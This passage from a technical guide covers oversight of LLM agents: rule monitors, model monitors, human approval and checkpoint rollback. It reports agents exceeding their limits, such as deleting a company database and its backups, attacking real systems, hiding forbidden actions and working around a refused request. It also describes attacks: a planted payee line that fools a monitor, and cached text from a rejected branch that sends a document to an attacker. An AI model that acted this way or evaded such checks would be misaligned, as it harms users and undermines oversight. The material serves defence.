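The trade-off between catching attacks and flagging harmless runs is worst for generic rules. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five rules that any company could reuse, such as no payment without an earlier approval. They tested the rules by replaying existing recordings through an established monitoring program, without running any agent. The rules flagged 71.8% of 483 attacks assembled from individually harmless calls and 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless AgentDojo runs. On banking tasks, they flagged 79% of the harmless runs.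 The recordings contain almost no approvals, so in practice the payment rule flagged every payment.

A more specific rule, which flagged a payment only if the payee had not appeared in earlier account data, did better. It flagged 24% of harmless banking runs, compared with 44% for the generic payment rule, though detection of successful attacks fell from 79% to 70%. The figures for harmless runs come from only 25 runs, but across 700 harmless runs from many models, the specific rule also removed 75 false alarms and added none. Because the study used recordings, it can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal.

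### Where written rules fail

A monitor enforces only the rules that someone has written. Suppose the agent misreads order 4417 as 4471, then looks up 4471 and refunds it. The amount is under $50, the agent has looked up the order, and the order has no earlier refund, so every rule above allows the payment. The shop also needs a rule that the customer on the order must match the sender of the complaint, but it may not realize this until it has refunded the wrong customer.

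Large companies leave such gaps too. Li and colleagues used VIGIL to check 216 runs of published skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for agents. It raised 44 alerts, of which they confirmed 34 as violations. In one case, NVIDIA's instructions set no limit on retries, so an agent kept resubmitting expensive computing jobs after they failed. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

Language models can help write the rules, but they make mistakes that a person has to find. When VIGIL's model translated a restriction on bulk calendar changes, it left out the word "bulk", so the monitor flagged an ordinary change to one appointment. In the AgentSpec tests, OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for household robots that were correct in about 96% of the cases they flagged but caught only 71% of the hazards.

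Rules about amounts, order and origin don't catch violations that depend on the meaning of a text. Kekatos and colleagues' generic rules flagged only 23.6% of the unsafe cases in a collection that included many privacy leaks and instances of bad advice. If the refund agent's email promises a customer a free replacement that the shop doesn't offer, a person or another model has to read the email to catch the error.

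Actions can also bypass the monitor, as the coverage tests in the previous section showed. VIGIL missed a case where an agent ran a single script that created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file. The policy required a check between the two actions, but VIGIL's record contained only the call to the script. FORGE likewise offers no guarantee about network connections that the agent's code opens without using the libraries FORGE monitors.

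Finally, an outsider may be able to supply the facts a rule depends on. Kekatos and colleagues attacked their own payee rule by planting one line, formatted like an entry in the account data, in the text that the agent read. The rule accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94% of the banking runs it had previously flagged. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99% of cases. The researchers fixed both rules by trusting a name only if a lookup made by the agent had returned it. This stopped all the planted lines without losing any detections or adding false alarms, but it would not help if the attacker controlled the database.

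The refund agent's rules should therefore take the amount, the card and the refund status from the order database and the payment service, and use the complaint only to find the order. Only the customer knows whether the lamp arrived broken, so the rules can't check that against those records, but a low limit on refunds issued without approval caps the cost of a false claim.

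## Using models and people to review an agent while it runs

Written rules can't reliably catch promises in the refund agent's email because a promise can be worded in any way. "We'll have a new lamp with you by Friday" commits the shop to a replacement without using the word "replacement". To catch promises like this, the shop needs a person to review the email or a second language model to act as a monitor.

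A model monitor gets its own instructions and its own context. For the email, the review might go like this:

1. The harness holds the email and sends the monitor the refund rules, the complaint, the order record and the draft.
2. The monitor's instructions contain a narrow question: does the draft promise anything that the rules don't allow, or state anything that the records contradict?
3. The monitor returns a score from 0 to 100 and the sentence that caused concern.
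4. If the score is above a threshold that the shop has chosen, the harness holds the email for a person. Otherwise it sends the email.

The same monitor could catch the mix-up between orders 4417 and 4471, because the complaint and the order record contain different names. Such comparisons look promising, since most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined contained unused evidence against the error. The monitor should work from the records, not the agent's summary of them, or it will repeat the agent's mistake. Because the monitor is also a language model, it can give different answers about the same email on different days, so the shop should use written rules to check amounts, cards and order numbers.

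### When to review, and what to do about a flag

Reviewing an action before the agent takes it can prevent harm but adds a delay. Reviewing it afterwards avoids this delay and is good enough where the shop can restore what the agent changed. In the refund run, the shop can't take back the payment or the email, so those two actions need review beforehand. If each review takes two seconds, the run lasts about 16 seconds instead of 12, which hardly matters to someone waiting for a refund. The same delay on each of several hundred file edits would be a nuisance to a programmer, who could instead let the agent edit a copy and have the result reviewed at the end.

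The share of actions that need advance review varies widely. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its model Claude classify 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an operator would need to review 80 of every 10,000 actions in advance. But nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people can undo most changes, and Claude could not see what customers' systems did with each call. By contrast, two of the refund agent's four tool calls are irreversible.

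Reviewing a random sample saves money, but it mostly measures problems instead of preventing them. If the shop reads one email in ten, nine out of ten bad emails go out unread. Sampling works well for finding faults that repeat across runs. If a new version of the prompt causes the agent to promise a replacement in 5% of its emails, a sample of 100 emails has a 99.4% chance of including at least one with that promise.

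When a monitor flags an action, the harness can log the flag, ask a person, pause the run or stop it. Stopping sounds safest but may not be. If the harness stops the refund run after the payment and before the database update, the money has gone while the order still shows no refund, and the next run may pay again. A pause keeps the run's state, so a person can let it finish. The shop might combine these choices as follows:

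| Action | Review | Response to a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | A sample, afterwards | Log it |
| Pay the refund | Rules and a model check on every payment, beforehand | Pause and ask a person |
| Update the database | Comparison with the payment record, afterwards | Log it and correct the entry |
| Send the email | A model check on every email, beforehand | Return it to the agent once, then ask a person |

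### What the monitor can examine

The monitor above examines actions and records. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal a warning sign that the action alone does not. For example, a payment for order 4471 looks ordinary even if the model wrote "the number is hard to read, probably 4471" before making it.

Written reasoning is becoming less dependable for monitoring. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that its GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

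That has increased interest in a model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a pair of models trained to turn these numbers into text. One model describes a list in words, and the other tries to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, which pushes the descriptions to carry information about it. During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions sometimes indicated that the model thought it was being tested, although it had not written this anywhere.

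Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true or readable descriptions, so a description can be wrong. However, the team found that descriptions became more informative during training, and it checked its audit findings with other methods. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a company using a model through an API doesn't have. The team has released trained versions for some popular open models.

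Mickens (2026), in *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, argues that no monitor of this kind can be completely sound. A model computes with numbers and uses language only for input and output, and translating between the two loses information. What the model writes, or what a probe extracts in words, may therefore misrepresent the computation that produced the action. Mickens concludes that operators will always need isolation that works without reading the model's language, such as rules that prevent data from the model from ever influencing certain parts of a system. FORGE and Tether, from the previous section, enforce rules of roughly this type. The argument seems right, but a monitor can be useful without being completely sound. One that catches nine harmful actions out of ten is well worth running, as long as the operator doesn't rely on it to catch them all.

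### Most alarms are false

Suppose an operator's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 5 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others. On an average day:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 100 | 104.5 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 9,895 | 9,895.5 |
| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

Only 4.3% of the alarms are real, or about one in 23. In general, if a share *h* of actions is harmful, the monitor catches a share *c* of those, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then

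share of alarms that are real = *hc* / (*hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

Here *h* is 0.0005, so even a small *f* makes most alarms false. At five minutes per alarm, one person would need almost nine hours to review a day's alarms. Raising the catch rate from 90% to 100% would add half a real alarm a day and would not reduce the workload. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave 10 false alarms a day, and about 31% of all alarms would be real. An automatic stop is a poor response for this monitor because it would halt about 100 harmless runs a day if each alarm came from a different run.

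Sending only the flagged actions to a slower, more expensive model can reduce false alarms. If that model dismisses 90% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, staff receive about 14 alarms a day, of which four are real. But the two stages together catch 81% of harmful actions, so they miss nearly one a day, while the first stage alone misses one every two days.

An operator won't normally know these rates in advance. Staff can count false alarms as they work through them, but harmful actions that the monitor missed are hard to find. In the example, staff would have to read about 20,000 unflagged actions to find one. Running the monitor on a test set of known harmful actions takes much less work, but the result depends on how closely the set resembles the harmful actions agents actually take.

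### Two monitors

Another option is to run two monitors side by side and respond if either raises an alarm. If each misses 10% of harmful actions and their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of harmful actions will get past both. If the second monitor instead misses half of what the first one missed, 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% will get past both. With 5 harmful actions a day, one then gets through every four days on average instead of every 20.

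Testing the monitors separately won't show how many harmful actions both miss. Out of 1,000 harmful test actions, each monitor could miss 100, matching its stated miss rate, and 50 of those could be the same actions. The operator has to run both monitors on the same test set and count the shared misses.

Some shared mistakes are unavoidable because some harmful actions are hard for any reviewer to recognise. But two copies of one model reading the same records will probably share many more mistakes than two checks that work differently. For the refund agent, a model that reads the email and a program that compares the payment with the order database should work better together than two models reading the email.

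The second monitor also raises false alarms. If half of them coincide with the first monitor's, the total rises from 100 to 150 a day. The pair catches one more harmful action every four days, so each extra catch comes with 200 extra false alarms, or about 17 hours of work. That work is worthwhile if the harmful action would empty a customer database, but not if it would misdirect $40.

### Monitoring at the laboratories

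AI developers run agents on their own systems at large scale. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that model monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, are now the main oversight of these agents. They set out six claims that a developer should be able to support. The first three are that monitors cover every internal use of agents, that they would detect a rogue deployment, and that they are trusted. The arithmetic above gives one reason to worry about monitors built in-house, since they may share blind spots with agents built from the same or a similar model.

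Under the proposal, independent evaluators would work inside the company and test these claims. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has announced a first pilot towards this with OpenAI. Anthropic similarly plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three things to measure publicly, including how well people oversee a laboratory's agents, and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures. Independent testing would be a real improvement, because outsiders now mostly have to take a laboratory's word for how well its monitors work.

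Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its priorities towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's internal activity directly, because written reasoning may reveal less in future. Lindsey's other reasons for the shift include incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

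### Approval and fatigue

Every alarm that the monitors pass on goes to a person, and many harnesses ask people for approval without using a monitor. Of the tool calls that Anthropic classified, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones, although one might want the reverse. Approving each step of a complex task takes far more of a person's time than doing so for a simple one.

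People also approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default. New users switch to approving everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

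That is plausible, but the reasons for the interruptions weaken the evidence. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%), so the rise in interruptions is a poor measure of how often users stop something harmful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, adds that users may keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust.

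*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions were approved automatically. Some users choose this mode because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, a person had received a request that gave too little information to judge. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

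Many products offer an "always allow" button to reduce the number of approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found this to be the most common remedy in production and the worst for security over time, because each click permanently expands what the agent may do without asking. The paper favours asking only about actions that look risky, an approach it found in research systems but not in any product. A model monitor can do this screening, and in the example above it would cut 10,000 possible requests a day to about 104.

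### What an approval request should contain

The agent usually writes the description the person reads, so a dangerous command may come with a calm explanation. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) therefore requires the harness to show its own reason for asking before the agent's words. The harness must never answer a request by itself during a run. If someone stops the run, the harness must withdraw all open requests, refuse any late answers, and tell the model that nobody rejected the action. When several requests are open, each answer should include its request's identifier, so that a click meant for a $40 refund can't approve a $400 one.

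Four of the five harnesses tested wait indefinitely for an answer. This is safer than approving by default, but it leaves a customer without a refund if the only approver has gone home. A shop could pass the request to a second person after an hour.

A refusal should also cover other ways of getting the same result. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests. The agent then continued another way, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the intended limit. If an employee refuses a refund on order 4417, the harness should block every further refund on that order until a person lifts the block. If it blocked only the one call, the agent could still try two refunds of $20.

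### How well people catch mistakes

A person who reads every request can still miss a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the supplied tests fail in two others, and had a silent defect that the tests did not catch in the remaining two. The participants knew that the tests covered only basic functionality.

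Reviewers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they caught one, so asking them how sure they were would not have helped identify the misses.

Few of the failures came from not checking at all. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did at least one check beyond the required tests. But in 23 cases the checks were generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. One task was to total a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases participants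 produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they didn't recognise it.

Experience with Python helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. They fixed 28% of the defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results.

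Attention seems to fade quickly once things go well. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second result comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak. But a reviewer of the monitor's alarms would see an average of 22 false alarms for every real one, a much longer run of harmless cases than anyone in the study faced.

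These were short exercises with planted defects, and the share fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so 39% is not a general rate for human reviewers. The study is more useful for showing where review fails. A reviewer's confidence in an approval is weak evidence that the approval is correct, and this matters for any company that uses human approval to meet a legal duty of oversight, such as the one in the EU AI Act.

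The refund agent's approval request should show the employee the evidence that could expose a mistake. A request that says only "Refund $40 for a broken lamp, order 4471?" is easy to approve without checking. If it also shows the complainant's name next to the name on the order, the employee can compare them in two seconds. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that their oversight begins as early as configuration and planning. The shop can likewise do much of its oversight before any run, when it decides what its requests will show.

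### How much review is enough

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, offer a way to calculate how much human review an agent needs. Their example is an agent that audits hospital records. It might have to determine whether a patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent gives an answer and states its confidence as a percentage. Answers above a threshold stand, and the rest go to a clinician. If *c* is the share of answers that stand without review, *a* the share of those that are right, and *r* the share of reviewed cases that end up right, then

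reliability = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*r*

The researchers chose each agent's threshold on 375 cases and tested it on 375 others. An agent qualified only if the lower end of a 95% confidence bound on its reliability met the target.

On their own, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The published figures imply that about 84% of Sonnet 5's unreviewed answers were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different confidence levels, and the only threshold that met the researchers' requirement sent every case to a clinician.

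The exact percentages depend on where the thresholds fell. Both agents were well above the target, at an estimated 86% for Sonnet 5 and 83% for GPT-5.4, so somewhat less review might have been enough. Still, an operator who compares agents only by accuracy could easily choose the one that needs a third more staff time.

The weak point is *r*, because no clinician reviewed these cases and Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review produces the right answer 90% of the time. This assumption caps reliability at 90%, however good the thresholds are, and at a target of 85% every agent needed review of more than 90% of its cases. If reviewers were right only half the time, Sonnet 5's estimated reliability at the same threshold would fall from 86% to 74%, below the target. People fixed 39% of the hidden defects in the programming study, which is a different measure but a good reason not to take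 90% for granted.

A shop can check how well its reviewers catch mistakes by adding a few test refunds that contain planted errors to the approval queue, with payment disconnected for those refunds, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

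## Saving checkpoints: what to save, how, and how often

Rules and reviewers will miss some mistakes, and some runs stop because a machine crashes. In both cases the operator needs a checkpoint to return to. A checkpoint restores only what it contains, and most agent products save less than their users probably expect.

### What a complete checkpoint contains

An agent's state sits in at least six places:

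| Part | Example | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context and position in the run | The complaint, the lookup result, and the fact that the email comes next | The agent starts again and may repeat the refund |
| Long-term memory | A note for later runs about a customer's new card | A false note from the bad run survives and misleads later runs |
| Files | Code that the agent edited | The agent's context describes edits that are not on the disk |
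| Running processes | A test server that the agent started | The next command fails because the server is gone |
| Databases | An order marked as refunded | The agent's report and the order record disagree |
| Cached model state | Stored computations for text that the rollback removed | The model acts on the removed text |

Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Crab*, measured how much some of these parts matter. They took tasks that three agents could solve, crashed each run once at a random point, and restored different parts of the state. This share of runs still ended correctly:

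| Restored | Claude Code, command-line tasks | iFlow CLI, command-line tasks | SWE-agent, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 13% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation and files | 28% | 42% | 100% |
| Conversation, files and processes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Restoring the files was enough for code repair, which mostly means editing files, but the command-line tasks often relied on programs that the agent had left running. These tests replayed recorded model replies, so the agents could not notice the damage and work around it. In a smaller test with a live model, restoring the conversation alone rescued 28% of 50 tasks. Restoring the files as well raised this only to 34%, apparently because some of the agents' repairs disturbed the run further.

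The saved parts must also come from the same moment. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) describes an agent that removes malware from a code repository, scans the result and records that it is clean. If a rollback restores the infected files but keeps the later conversation, the agent may release the infected code as verified, even though every restored item is a faithful copy. The simplest precaution is to save everything between tool calls, when no tool is halfway through a change.

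A rollback should leave out the audit log and the active approvals, which Shah and Kathrotia keep in a separate data store. If the shop rolled these back with everything else, it would erase the evidence of the mistake, and an approval the agent had already used for a refund would look unused.

### Cached model state

A model server can keep a key-value (KV) cache of intermediate results for text it has already processed, so that it does not have to reprocess the whole context at every step. After a rollback removes part of the conversation from the harness's copy, the cache may still include that part.

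Shah and Kathrotia cite a finding that such leftovers changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. The experiment behind it is by Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, and it went like this:

1. An agent has to send a sensitive document. Its instructions authorise one recipient, the finance desk.
2. The agent reads a retrieved document, a tool result or a user message that names an attacker's address as the recipient.
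3. The application rejects this branch of the run and deletes it from the conversation, but keeps the session's cache.
4. The application tells the agent to go ahead and send. The attacker's address appears nowhere in the text it sends to the model.
5. For comparison, the researchers repeat step 4 with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned conversation.

The document went to the attacker in 25 of the 63 cases with the old cache, and never with the rebuilt one. The new text was identical in both versions, so the difference must come from the cache.

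The 63 cases come from testing seven open-weight models in nine variations each, so 25 out of 63 is not a failure rate for deployed agents. Two of the models failed in all nine variations and three failed in none. Each model behaved exactly as it had when the attacker's text was still in the conversation, which suggests that a model able to resist planted text will also resist what remains of it after a rollback. The usual remedies did not solve the problem. Among the five models retested, an instruction to distrust rejected content cut the failures from 25 to 14 out of 45. When the rollback was done with the built-in function of LangGraph, a popular agent framework, all 25 failures remained.

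Rebuilding the cache, cutting it back to the rollback point, and restoring a copy saved earlier each fixed the problem every time. An operator needs one of these fixes only if the application keeps a session's cache. Some servers, such as vLLM, look up cached results by the exact text of each request, so removed text cannot come back that way. Zhang and Yang list the hidden caches of commercial providers as unknown. For those, Shah and Kathrotia suggest resending the context after a rollback, either without server-side state or with a changed opening so the server can't reuse its cache.

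### Saving the workflow state

The cheapest checkpoint holds only what the agent framework itself manages. In LangGraph, a developer describes the agent as a graph whose nodes are operations such as a model call or a tool call. Wu, Li and colleagues describe how the framework saves and restores a run:

1. LangGraph runs the nodes whose turn it is. When they have all finished, it saves a snapshot with the messages, the intermediate results and the list of nodes to run next.
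2. It stores the snapshot in a database such as SQLite or PostgreSQL, under an identifier for that run.
3. After a crash, the application loads the latest snapshot with that identifier. It can also pick an older one.
4. LangGraph continues with the next nodes. Anything that ran after the snapshot runs again, including model calls and tool calls.

For the refund agent, each snapshot would be a few kilobytes of text, so the shop could save one after every step without using much storage. CrewAI, a similar framework, by default saves only when a task is complete, so a crash near the end of a long task loses most of the work.

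These checkpoints do not cover files, processes or databases. If the refund agent marks order 4417 as refunded and the shop then restores a checkpoint from before the refund, the agent's context will show the order as not refunded, but the database will still list it as refunded. A payment node that runs again may repeat the payment unless the payment service recognises the duplicate request.

### Versioning files

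Most coding agents save files in some form so that users can restore them. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code copies a file before one of its editing tools changes it, and treats each prompt that starts a turn as a restore point. These checkpoints do not cover changes made by a shell command, unless an editing tool had already modified the same file in the main conversation. For example, rewinding will not recover a folder of photographs that the agent deleted with a shell command. According to Anthropic, the checkpoints also usually leave out edits by subagents, the helper agents to which Claude Code hands parts of a task.

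Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, tries to cover shell commands as well. As Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* describes it:

1. Before the agent edits a file or runs a command from a list of destructive ones, such as `rm` or `mv`, Hermes saves the project's files in a hidden Git repository, separate from the user's own. It does this at most once per directory in each turn.
2. When the user requests a rollback, Hermes first saves the current files, so that the user can reverse the rollback too.
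3. It restores the files that its editing tools wrote and skips any that have changed since, to protect the user's own edits. A file that a shell command altered may therefore need the full restore, which overwrites everything.
4. It removes the last turn from the conversation, so that the context matches the files.

The list of commands is the weak point, because a script can delete files without using any of them. In the command-line recordings that Wu, Chang and colleagues examined, 60% of tool calls were shell commands, and only 5.3% of those contained the symbol that redirects output to a file. Cline, another coding agent, saves the whole project folder after every file edit and terminal command, so its checkpoints include any changes a script made inside that folder.

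Hermes turns checkpoints off by default. When the user turns them on, Hermes skips files over 10 MB and takes no checkpoints of an agent that works inside a container. If a snapshot fails, the command runs anyway. That is reasonable for a hobby project, but a company should make its harness refuse a destructive command until the checkpoint exists.

Replit's checkpoints include the files, installed packages, settings, conversation, agent memory and database contents. Replit takes them at milestones, such as a finished feature or the start of a repair, so one checkpoint may cover many changes. A rollback doesn't restore the database by default, so users should check what a product restores as well as what it saves.

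Research systems have begun to link the conversation more closely to the files. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the context and the project folder together at every model decision, but nothing outside the folder.

### Snapshotting the whole sandbox

Many companies run agents in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine with its own files and processes. A snapshot of the sandbox includes changes made by scripts, installed packages and background programs. The usual tool for saving processes is CRIU, an open-source program that freezes a running process, writes its memory and open files to disk, and can later rebuild it from that copy.

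Saving memory takes much longer than saving files. Wu, Chang and colleagues found that file snapshots took at most 22 milliseconds, while 16 simultaneous CRIU copies of 128 MB each took 1.3 seconds, and 64 copies of 1 GB each took 47 seconds. With 96 sandboxes on one machine, taking a full snapshot after every turn made Claude Code's tasks take 3.8 times as long.

Newer systems save only what has changed. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, measured how much an agent changes in one step of a code-repair task: about 12% of the process memory and 0.005% of the file data. Their system takes advantage of this as follows:

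1. The agent finishes an action and waits for the model's next reply, so nothing in the sandbox is in the middle of a change.
2. DeltaBox makes a frozen copy of the agent's process. The copy shares memory with the original until one of them changes it, which makes the copying fast.
3. DeltaBox makes the current layer of files read-only and puts an empty layer on top. Later edits go into the new layer.
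4. CRIU writes the changed memory to disk in the background, in case DeltaBox later has to drop the frozen copy to free memory.
5. To restore, DeltaBox discards the running process, switches back to the old file layers and starts a new process from the frozen copy.

On the same code-repair runs, the average times were:

| System | Save | Restore |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 11 ms | 2 ms |
| CRIU with copied files | 568 ms | 610 ms |
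| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| E2B, run on the team's own server | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| Copying the files at the start and repeating the agent's commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

The comparison is not quite equal, because E2B and CubeSandbox save a whole virtual machine, while DeltaBox leaves out the operating-system kernel and any files outside the project it manages. But the difference is large for a search that returns to earlier states dozens of times. Saving and restoring took about 42% of the running time with E2B and 1–2% with DeltaBox. Half a second hardly matters to an operator who restores a sandbox once a month.

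StateFork, released in June by DAPLab (2026) at Columbia University, gives several such systems the same interface, so a team could use it to compare them on its own agent.

A sandbox snapshot doesn't cover a database on another server. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines file and process snapshots with a record of how to reverse each change to a remote service. For a database, the system saves the old values of the affected rows in the same transaction that changes them, so after a crash either both are kept or neither is. The system added 1–3% to the time that system and database administration tasks took. Saving old row values suits the refund shop much better than restoring its entire order database, which would erase orders that other customers placed while the agent was working.

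### Logging completed steps

Durable execution saves the result of each completed step and rebuilds the rest by running the program again. Temporal is probably the best-known product of this kind. If the refund agent crashes after the payment, recovery works like this:

1. Before the crash, the runtime wrote the result of each model call and tool call to a log on another machine, including the payment's confirmation number.
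2. The runtime notices that the worker has stopped responding and starts the program again from the top, perhaps on a different computer.
3. Whenever the program reaches a step that is in the log, the runtime returns the logged result and does not run the step. The agent's context fills up again within moments, and nobody pays for the model calls twice.
4. At the first step without a logged result, here the database update, the program runs normally again.

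The runtime must return the model's logged replies because the model might answer differently the second time. The rest of the program must make the same choices on every run, so anything that varies, such as the current time or a random number, must also come from the log. A new version of the program may no longer match an old log, so a shop that updates its agent during the day should let runs in progress finish on the old version. If a crash comes after the money has moved but before the runtime logs the result, the payment step runs again.

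Restate's *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency* argues that a checkpoint library cannot supervise itself, because it dies with the process it is saving. Someone or something else has to notice the failure, find the right run and restart it. Restate has an interest in this argument because it sells a durable-execution product, but the argument is correct. It matters most for agents that run unattended overnight.

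Durable execution protects against crashes but doesn't correct the agent's own mistakes. If the agent misread order 4417 as 4471 before the crash, replaying the log will restore the wrong number. Durable execution also doesn't restore files or processes on the lost machine. The refund agent barely needs those, so a log of steps plus the old row values would cover nearly everything the shop can restore. A coding agent also needs sandbox snapshots.

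### How often to save

Frequent checkpoints take time, and rare ones lose more work in a crash. John Young worked out the balance for long computations in 1974. Let *C* be the time one checkpoint costs, *M* the mean time between failures, and *T* the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share *C*/*T* of the time. A failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints and so loses *T*/2 of work, which happens once every *M*. Together:

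share of time lost = *C*/*T* + *T*/(2*M*)

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives

*T* = √(2*CM*)

If saving a checkpoint takes 2 seconds and the agent fails once an hour, *T* = √(2 × 2 × 3,600) = 120 seconds. The operator then loses 3.3% of the time, half to saving checkpoints and half to repeating work. Saving every 60 or every 240 seconds would raise the loss only to 4.2%, so a rough estimate of the failure rate is enough.

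The measured costs from the previous sections give very different intervals, again with one failure an hour:

| Checkpoint | Cost | Best interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 0.011 s | 9 s | 0.2% |
| E2B | 1.07 s | 88 s | 2.4% |
| CRIU, 64 copies of 1 GB at once | 47 s | almost 10 minutes | 16% |

These figures assume that the agent pauses for each checkpoint, but agents spend much of their time waiting for the model, and Crab and DeltaBox save during that wait. If the model replies before the checkpoint is finished, Crab holds the reply until it is, so the agent never continues without a checkpoint. In Crab's tests with 64 sandboxes on one machine, this delayed 95% of the tasks by less than half a percent. When saving causes almost no delay, the best interval under the formula is close to zero, and storage becomes the main limit on how often to save.

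Saving at a fixed interval also takes no account of what the agent is doing. The documentation for Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, gives the example of a checkpoint every three turns. But in the Crab tests, between 70% and 87% of turns changed no files or processes that a restored run would need. Crab monitors system calls and memory to find the turns that did, and missed none in a hand-checked sample of 2,063. With a timed schedule, the last checkpoint can also be two minutes old when the agent runs a command that empties a folder. For most agents, it is better to save after every change and again before anything destructive. The refund agent's whole run lasts 12 seconds and its state is tiny, so the shop should save after every tool call.

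### Keeping older checkpoints

Young's formula assumes that someone notices a failure at once. This is true of a crash, but an agent's mistake can go unnoticed for hours, and every checkpoint taken in the meantime contains it.

In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error occurred a median of 18% of the way through. In a one-hour run with a checkpoint every two minutes, that is just before minute 11. If somebody notices the error at the end, the last clean checkpoint is the one from minute 10, and the 25 after it all contain the error. An operator who kept only the latest 20 checkpoints, Hermes's default limit for a project, would have none from before minute 22. The refund shop might not hear about a misdirected refund until a customer complains the following week.

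Keeping every checkpoint is expensive, since saving one every two minutes produces 21,600 in 30 days. Operators usually keep fewer checkpoints from older periods. For example, they could keep every checkpoint from the last hour, one per hour from the last day and one per day from the last month, which is about 84 in all. However, if a mistake happened two weeks ago, the last clean checkpoint may be up to a day older than the mistake, and choosing the right one takes some care.

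### Where to keep them

An agent that can delete the data should not be able to delete the checkpoints. In April, Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that an agent in the coding tool Cursor had destroyed a company's database in nine seconds. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, names the company as the startup PocketOS and writes that the agent came across a cloud-service key in the code and also deleted the backups. The loss of the backups is less certain than the loss of the database, because Smith's account was posted months later on a developers' community site. It is plausible, though, since one key often gives access to both.

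The Swedish television season mentioned earlier raises the same question of access. The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

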